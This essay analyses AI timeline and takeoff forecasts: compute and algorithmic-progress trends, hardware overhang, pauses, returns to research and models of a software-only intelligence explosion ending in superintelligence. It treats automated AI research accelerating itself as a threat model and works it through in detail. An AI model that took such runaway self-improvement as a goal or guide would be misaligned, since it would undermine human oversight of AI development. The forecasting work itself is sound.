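Cotra's update didn't revise the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year asked whether she still thought it took two and a half years. The original estimate came mainly from six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, a period in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because a broad system might be harder to improve than a narrow one, and wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

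Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was her least accurate. By Alexander's accounting in Astral Codex Ten, she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%, or threefold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she expected, and the algorithmic error explains about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Alexander attributes this error to the benchmark she used, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while plenty remained in frontier AI.

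Alexander also cites a recalculation by John Crox, who put newer figures into Davidson's takeoff model in 2025 and moved its date for full automation from about 2040 to 2030. Faster growth in computing power and algorithms alone moved the date to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from an estimate, based on little direct evidence, that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024.

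At least two readers had noticed the weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model depended on one or two vague guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used distributions. In the simplified calculation, a one-in-four chance that algorithms improve threefold a year would have given a one-in-four chance of a date around 2033.

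### The same trend as good news and bad

Forecasters can also disagree about whether a fact about computing power should move their dates forward or back. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known by its original title, "AI and Compute", showed that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling every 3.4 months, or about tenfold a year. OpenAI thought the trend might well continue for several years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only millions of dollars while the world spent a trillion a year on hardware. Many people took this growth as a sign that powerful AI was closer than they had thought.

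Carey worked out how long anyone could pay for such growth. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than experiments were growing, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. From about $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in around four years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six. A thousandfold improvement from specialised chips would extend the trend by another three or four years. The trend would therefore have to end within 3.5 to 10 years, although even 3.5 years would take it past the median estimate for a simulated childhood.

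Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* went further and argued that the data could just as easily be bad news for future AI progress. If computing power had grown faster than people thought, each increase had achieved less than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. In other fields, such as drug development, researchers usually see rapidly rising inputs as a reason to worry about future progress.

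Suppose a forecaster believed that the computing power used in the largest experiments grew only a hundredfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the end of OpenAI's trend. Each factor of ten would then account for half of the progress between them. The true figure is about five and a half factors of ten, so each accounts for less than a fifth. If a government could afford about five more, the forecaster should now expect about as much progress again before growth stops, rather than two and a half times as much.

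Suppose the forecaster thinks 6 × 10^26 FLOP will be enough, regardless of progress so far. AlphaGo Zero used about three and a half orders of magnitude less. Closing that gap would take more than ten years at the slower rate and less than four at OpenAI's rate. The same data shorten this forecast but make the previous one more pessimistic, because this forecaster measures the remaining distance in computation, while the previous one measured it in past progress.

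Garfinkel accepted that the optimistic reading could be right but thought it needed three further arguments. A forecaster would have to estimate the required computation from evidence unrelated to recent progress, and show both that it would become available before growth stalled and that having it would nearly be enough to produce AI. Even then, the data would hardly change the probability that AI would arrive soon. They would mostly change the date the forecaster expected if it did arrive soon.

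The trend broke almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Continuing the trend would have required a training run about a hundred times larger than GPT-3's, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, also concluded that developers couldn't sustain the earlier rate for long. OpenAI had probably overestimated that rate. A 2022 study of 118 systems, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4, and about ten months for the largest models.

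Garfinkel was right about the slowdown, but it didn't lead to disappointing progress. GPT-3 used only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero and was far more general.

### Chips and algorithms in 2026

Growth in the computing power used for training runs later recovered, and Epoch AI estimates that it averaged about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2025. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

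If the computing power used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips would double each year. A share that started at 1% would reach 100% in under seven years. The size of individual data centres imposes a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. To make training runs grow faster than that, developers must train for longer or link several sites.

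Spending on computing is approaching limits like the ones Carey described. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If its spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the annual total would pass 1% of US GDP, roughly $300 billion, in about a year and a half. Cotra's ceiling applied to a single training run, so the comparison is loose, but Anthropic's spending can't keep growing this fast for many years unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

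The growth rate of computing power depends on how it is measured. The world's stock of AI chips can perform 2.6 times as many operations as a year earlier, but its capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6-fold, because that also depends on memory and communication between chips. The first figure is more relevant to training a system, and the second to how many copies can work at once.

Algorithmic progress is even harder to estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how quickly the price of running open models of a given ability falls and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, found a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this nearly matches two other estimates, one by Epoch AI and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI measured the cost of training,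 *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running a finished model, and Amodei was guessing.

Other methods give very different estimates. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) holds the data and model size fixed and finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less training compute later models need to match an earlier one, and finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the improvement may come from better training data.

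The table shows what these rates would mean for a developer that needs a thousand times more effective compute and whose physical computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 5.0 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 3.4 |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 1.9 |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 1.4 |

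Garfinkel's argument also applies here. If algorithms have been improving 16-fold a year, then recent advances took far more effective compute than the threefold estimate implies. The next ones may too, so the developer might need much more than a thousandfold increase. A forecaster who learns of a faster rate should bring dates forward only if the estimate of the compute required is based on something other than recent progress.

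### What a slowdown in computing power would do

Newer forecasts use Cotra's calculation, but usually without the comparison to the brain. Lifland and colleagues, for example, use time horizons to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need. Forecasts of this kind need an assumption about what happens to the time-horizon trend if growth in computing power slows.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer this. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and developers improve their algorithms by running experiments that use computing power E:

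Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent β sets how much harder further improvements are to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to hold steady, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, slower growth in that total therefore slows algorithmic progress in the same proportion.

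Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that can only happen if F is a power law, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A time horizon that doubles every seven months takes two and a half years to grow from 8 hours to a working month of 160 hours, while one that doubles every fourteen months takes five years.

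To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers divided computation between model size and data. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

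They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, the model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

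The model assumes that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. If AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, the delays will be shorter.

Recent data don't fit strict proportionality very well. Growth in new chip capacity slowed after 2023, while METR's time-horizon trend appears to have sped up. The comparison is imperfect because the world's chip supply differs from one company's research budget and the speed-up may be temporary. If growth in OpenAI's own research computing slows around 2028, as the company projected, that would provide a stronger test.

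## Whether spare computing power makes takeoff faster

If the software for capable AI comes late, its developer may already have far more computing power than one copy needs, and could run thousands of copies from the first day. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses that term for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. If the software comes while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be costly and therefore rare.

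Other people use the term differently. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post that advises writers to define the term or avoid it, describes asking friends what it means. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That isn't much help to a forecaster, because with good enough algorithms a very small amount of hardware would do. Four kinds of spare computing power are worth keeping apart:

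- Chips that stand idle or do other work until a developer switches them to the new AI.
- Chips that old algorithms waste. This is the sense in LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, where a new algorithm gets far more out of existing machines.
- Chips that a developer needed to train a model and can then use to run many copies of it.
- Chips that pile up during a pause in AI development, because factories keep making them while nobody trains larger models.

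In each case, the amount that a laboratory could actually use matters more than the world's total supply.

### The argument from late software

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a version of Moravec's hardware argument on which human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack its assumption that the software will soon follow cheap hardware. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow for takeoff if the critics were right. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives the reasoning:

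1. AI progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that have to follow one another, so extra hardware and extra researchers do little to speed it up.
2. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime and passes the level that a human-level program needs.
3. Spare hardware lets the program run faster, think more powerfully or work in many copies.
4. The more of this effective intelligence there is, the faster the intelligence explosion.

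If the software for human-level AI arrives after the hardware is already plentiful, it could set off a very sharp takeoff. If hardware is the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as any project can afford. Its developer won't be able to run many more copies, so the takeoff will at first be only as fast as hardware growth. Salamon (2011) made a similar case with more emphasis on speed, arguing that a brain runs at a fixed rate but software runs faster on faster machines, so a program that arrives late might think far faster than a person.

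The size of the overhang depends on how late the software arrives. Suppose hardware capacity grows by a factor g each year, and the software arrives d years after a developer could first afford to run one copy. The developer can then run g^d copies. If capacity doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, a ten-year delay allows 32 copies and a twenty-year delay about 1,000.

Sandberg supported the first premise by pointing out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. The premise looks weaker now because deep learning kept improving as developers used more computation, as a forecaster would expect if hardware had been a large part of the obstacle.

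The first premise also undermines the fourth. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten on the same problem. If so, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would run into the same bottleneck. Running each copy faster would help more than adding copies, but it wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes a month. The argument only works if AI researchers escape a limit that held human researchers back for decades, and whether they would depends on the returns to research effort.

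Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. That argument is now easier to make, because growth in computing power could slow down, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' projection. AI would then arrive late because of a hardware shortage, and developers would have little spare computing power when it did. A late arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely only to the extent that software caused the delay.

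### A measured case in chess

Chess provides a direct measure of how much computing power old algorithms wasted. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, describes an attempt to find the slowest machine on which a modern program, Stockfish 8, would play at Kasparov's level. The experimenter simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of Stockfish and older programs, varying how many positions Stockfish could search in a game, and used old benchmarks to convert the results into processor speeds and approximate years.

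The chess engine Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 with 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could perform 70 million. With the right software, an ordinary computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. On a typical 1997 PC, Stockfish would have had a rating of about 3,000, according to the follow-up post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. At its largest, the gap between old and new algorithms equalled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power.

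The experimenter put the error in the computing figures at under 50%, which is small compared with the gap. A bigger uncertainty is that the test gave every simulated machine the same memory, which may make the oldest ones look better than they were. The gap also shrank on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much. On the other hand, nobody knows how good a chess program could be, so comparing old software with one later program doesn't measure all the computing power the old software wasted.

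Newer algorithms don't always run well on older machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old computers might not be able to run such programs at all. If AGI depends on a new type of chip, existing chips won't help much, and the overhang will be small until factories have made enough new ones.

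Chess had a ten-year overhang but no sudden takeoff, because programmers improved their programs gradually, without a jump large enough to count in AI Impacts' study. Wasteful algorithms make takeoff faster only if one insight removes most of the waste, or if the first capable AI quickly finds the remaining improvements itself.

### Spare chips in 2026

Shulman and Sandberg's contrast leaves out a kind of overhang that modern AI always has. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the machines that trained it can run a great many copies. Let N be the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), D the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it trains on, and T the length of the training run in seconds. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token and training it takes about 6N, so the training machines perform 6ND/T operations per second. If each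 copy processes r tokens per second, those machines can run

copies = (6ND/T) / (2Nr) = 3D/(Tr)

The chips used to train a model could later run many copies of it at once. If the model was trained on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days and each copy works at 35 tokens per second, those chips could run about 200,000 copies. The model's size doesn't affect this result, because the computing power needed per token is proportional to size in both training and use. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 post, puts the number in the millions for an AGI that resembles today's language models. The number would probably be lower in practice because, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, chips generating text often have to wait for data to move in and out of memory.

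A developer gets this overhang no matter how early AI arrives, which weakens the claim that a hardware-limited AI would start with few copies. But every large language model so far has come with the same overhang. The first model that can do AI research well will therefore replace a huge number of copies of slightly weaker models that were already helping with research, so the jump when it arrives may be modest.

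Idle chips are probably a smaller reserve, since firms buy chips when they expect to use them. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on request length. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in eighteen months. Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain.

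A later analysis, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), leaves open the possibility of surplus computing power. It uses projected shipments of memory chips from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI agents the new hardware could run. With today's most capable models, agents running around the clock would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Falling prices could account for some of the difference, but if demand doesn't grow fast enough, many chips will be underused.

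Chips that are already in use can be redirected to a better AI. A company that runs an older model for its customers can load a better one onto the same machines, and a laboratory with a very valuable AI could outbid other users. Epoch AI reports that most AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, in uses such as smaller developers' language models, image generation and recommendation systems. A laboratory that already controls a tenth of the world's AI computing power can gain at most a factor of ten by taking over the rest. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this possible gain was shrinking in 2025 because their computing power grew faster than the industry's.

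*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how quickly an overhang could build up. At 4.6-fold a year, a thousandfold overhang would take about four and a half years to accumulate, compared with twenty at the pace of Moore's law. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would take a little over seven years.

These rates would not hold through a long delay in software. Shulman and Sandberg could assume that computers would keep improving whether or not AI worked, since people bought them for other reasons. But today's data centres depend on AI revenue. If AI stopped improving for several years, buyers would order fewer chips and the overhang would grow more slowly.

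### Whether a pause builds an overhang

A common argument against pausing AI development is that chips would accumulate in the meantime, so progress would jump when development resumed. For the same reason, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff. The usual reply is that AI development is the main reason for building so many chips.

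Suppose governments ban training runs larger than the current record for three years. If the stock of computing power still grows 2.6-fold a year, it will be about 18 times larger when the ban ends. If demand falls and the stock only doubles every two years, it will be less than three times larger. The largest runs recently grew about fivefold a year, so if they can grow in proportion to the stock, about 21 months of normal growth would happen at once in the first case and about eight months in the second.

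Three years of uninterrupted fivefold annual growth would have made the largest training run 125 times bigger, so in both cases the pause leaves developers with smaller runs than they would otherwise have had by that date. But some of the growth comes suddenly, which particularly worries people concerned about a fast takeoff. Better algorithms could make the jump larger. If researchers kept improving them threefold a year through small experiments, they would add another factor of 27, untested at full scale.

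The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that restricts only large training runs and ends all at once. It is much weaker if the limit on training runs rises gradually, or if the pause also covers chip production. Sandberg's summary mentions slowing Moore's law as a precaution against a late breakthrough, but expresses doubt that anyone would want to do this.

### Updating both forecasts at once

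If arrival date and takeoff speed depend on the same obstacle, news about the obstacle should change both forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to software-limited and hardware-limited progress. The chance of a takeoff in under a year is 60% if software is the limit and 20% if hardware is. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

Then a much larger training run produces disappointing results, which the forecaster considers twice as likely if software is the limit. The odds become 2:1 in favour of software, and the chance of a fast takeoff rises to

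2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 47%

The expected arrival date may also move later. If the average date was 2040 for software-limited progress and 2032 for hardware-limited progress, the overall average moves from 2036 to 2037 as the software-limited case becomes more likely. A forecaster who treats disappointing results as a sign that everything will happen more slowly would correctly move the date later but wrongly predict a slower takeoff.

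The table also assumes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2035 if software is the limit, and a 70% chance if hardware is. Within each case, arrival date and takeoff speed are independent.

| Outcome | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2035, fast takeoff | 16% | 17% |
| Before 2035, slower takeoff | 34% | 27% |
| 2035 or later, fast takeoff | 24% | 30% |
| 2035 or later, slower takeoff | 26% | 27% |

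The chance of an early and fast takeoff hardly changes, although the chance of a fast takeoff has gone up by seven points. A government planning for the 2040s would therefore have reason to react to the news, but one preparing for a crisis before 2035 would not. Someone who had only the separate forecasts, 50% for an early arrival and 40% for a fast takeoff, might multiply them and get 20% for both instead of 16%. If 2035 comes without AGI or any other news, that alone raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 40% to 48%.

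These results depend on how much the chance of a fast takeoff differs between the two cases. That chance under hardware-limited progress might be 40% rather than 20%, because the hardware used to train an AI can also run copies of it. The forecaster would then start with a 50% overall chance of a fast takeoff, and the same news would raise it only to 53%.

Forecasters need one joint distribution that gives a probability for each combination of arrival date and takeoff speed. They can't assume that a later arrival always means a faster takeoff, because other factors link early arrival with fast takeoff. For example, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes both more likely.

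## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

A large population of AI researchers can cause a fast takeoff only if it gets past the obstacles that slowed human researchers. The argument that it would describes a loop:

1. Better AI does more of the work of AI research, which gives a company far more research labour.
2. The extra labour finds better algorithms, data and training methods sooner.
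3. These improvements make the next AI more capable and cheaper to run.
4. The company puts the new AI to work on research, and the loop starts again.

If automated AI research speeds itself up while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion. Forecasters concentrate on software because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while chips with a better design must first be manufactured. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers; such companies now employ thousands.

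A technology that helps improve itself doesn't necessarily improve faster and faster. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, without explosive progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-improving AI might not produce the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good considered certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

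### Returns to research effort

Forecasters describe this balance with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But to double efficiency again, the total effort since research began has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers to do it:

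length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress fades when r is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so some other limit would have to slow progress. Training time might do so quite early, because the sixth doubling would take about two months, and Chan and colleagues note that a leading training run can now take three months or more. Developers could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run.

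An r slightly above 1 doesn't produce a sudden takeoff either. In this calculation, the pace of progress is proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/r. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that at such values, with no other bottlenecks, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. That would require efficiency to improve about 130-fold if r is 1.9 and a millionfold if r is 1.2. At the low end, the forecast depends on whether algorithms can improve that much.

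If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the ratio of their growth rates is an estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures for both. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency include 1.5-fold for small models, threefold for the initial training of language models and tenfold for all the methods that go into a model. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold.

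| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort grows 2.5-fold, like staff | r if effort grows 3.3-fold, like chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 3× | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 10× | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Published figures can thus put r above or below 1. Even with the middle estimate of efficiency, the result depends on whether research effort is measured in people or chips. The proper measure is an average of all the inputs, weighted by what laboratories spend on each, but laboratories don't publish how they divide their spending.

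### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that new ideas have to be tested. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe such situations with a constant-elasticity production function. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, L the research labour of people and AI, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of computing power. Effective research effort is

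F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour and chips can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon becomes almost useless without more chips.

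Take K = L = 1 and γ = ½, then multiply labour by ten and leave computing power alone. With σ = 2 the exponent inside the brackets is ½, and effort rises to

(½ + ½√10)² = 4.3

With σ = ½ the exponent is −1, and effort rises only to

1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1.8

The gap between the two cases widens as labour grows:

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
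| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 |

With σ = ½, no amount of labour can raise effort above 2, which would stop an explosion. But when labour only doubles, the three cases give almost the same effort, so a company that has had a modest boost from its AI tools can't tell from that boost which case it is in.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when an explosion is possible after AI becomes a perfect substitute for human researchers. They used nearly the same growth equation as the model of compute slowdowns described earlier, but with F in place of experimental compute:

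dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) F^λ

In this notation r is λ/β. The conditions for an explosion are:

- σ > 1: r must exceed 1.
- σ = 1: (1−γ)r must exceed 1.
- σ < 1: β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because it would allow a constant number of human researchers to cause an explosion without help from AI. The middle condition is also hard to meet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight, 1−γ, is one third, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any estimate in the table above.

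### Two estimates of the elasticity

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and chips from 2014 to 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that keeps its costs down will respond by using more computing power per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises when chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

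Their second specification counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computation, so a laboratory with far more chips may still be unable to run more of them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

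The data are too weak to show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing on research as on training, a ratio from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. An error of a constant factor in the ratio wouldn't affect either elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The second elasticity estimate is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

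Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against their first specification. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changes the estimate of σ, which they say shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the right input. This argument is weaker than it seems because they calculated research computing from training computing, so the added variable is part of the quantity they were trying to explain.

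The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu priced chips. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Under their own conditions, an estimate below 1 would rule out an explosion unless β is negative, yet they call the results of their checks qualitatively similar. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with an uncertainty range that includes 1.

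Someone who was undecided about σ before reading these results should therefore stay close to undecided. It matters more whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better. If extrapolation improved as quickly as AI labour grew, the number of useful experiments could keep rising on the same chips, whereas a one-time improvement would only raise the limit on that number.

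### Work that AI can't yet do

Human labour could be a bottleneck as well as chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental computing aside and treats the many tasks within AI research as complements. In this model, better technology both increases the research labour each chip supplies and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Faster work on the automated tasks does little to speed up research if the tasks left to people still limit its pace.

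According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If people had previously done all that work and could now spend the freed time on the remaining 74%, the work as a whole would go at most 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The same calculation gives a limit of 10 times at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%, so most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks.

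Some improvements also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, so AI could at most double its efficiency. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training where results are easy to check and then stalls on the others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run. Even if AI reduced one process's share to zero, the run would still need half as much computing power as before, and further work on that process would not reduce it.

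Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

The first quantity is r. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the whole product using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation and say the gain has been growing recently.

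A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. Nine per cent is roughly 0.6 of the strength the loop would need to sustain itself. If that strength stayed constant, every 1% of progress from extra people and chips would eventually bring another 0.6%, which would bring another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Progress would be two and a half times as fast as without the loop, but it would still depend on adding people and chips. The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and if they overstate it, the loop is weaker than estimated.

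Acceleration could also be confined to AI research. This research is easy to automate partly because an AI can test a change to an algorithm and see the result quickly, while in biology it may have to wait for slow and noisy experiments. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere in the economy grew at a steady pace.

### What the main takeoff models assume

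Davidson's 2023 takeoff model takes its estimate of how much computation is needed to train AGI from Cotra's biological anchors. It divides hardware and software research into many tasks and assumes that AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. According to the AI Futures Project, the amount of research done in the model depends on the share of tasks automated and the computing power available for AI labour and experiments. A growth equation with diminishing returns converts that research into software efficiency, which raises effective compute and allows AI to automate more tasks.

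Crox refit this model with newer inputs in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson doesn't claim that the model works well for the period after full automation.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, models that period. The model starts when AI can do all AI research and needs only three main inputs: the initial speed-up from this AI, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In the model, r can fall below 1 during the explosion, which would end it early.

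*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help or more computing power, and then how much AI would speed them up. The forecast starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the best human coder's work much faster and in many copies.

| Step | Years needed by people alone (median) | Speed-up at start and end | Median date of arrival |
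|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5× to 25× | July 2027 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25× to 250× | November 2027 |
| To artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250× to 2,000× | April 2028 |

The second step shows how nineteen years can become a few months. If the speed-up grows by a steady percentage with each year's worth of work, the step takes

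19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 = 0.30 years

or about three and a half months. If every speed-up were half as large, every step would take twice as long.

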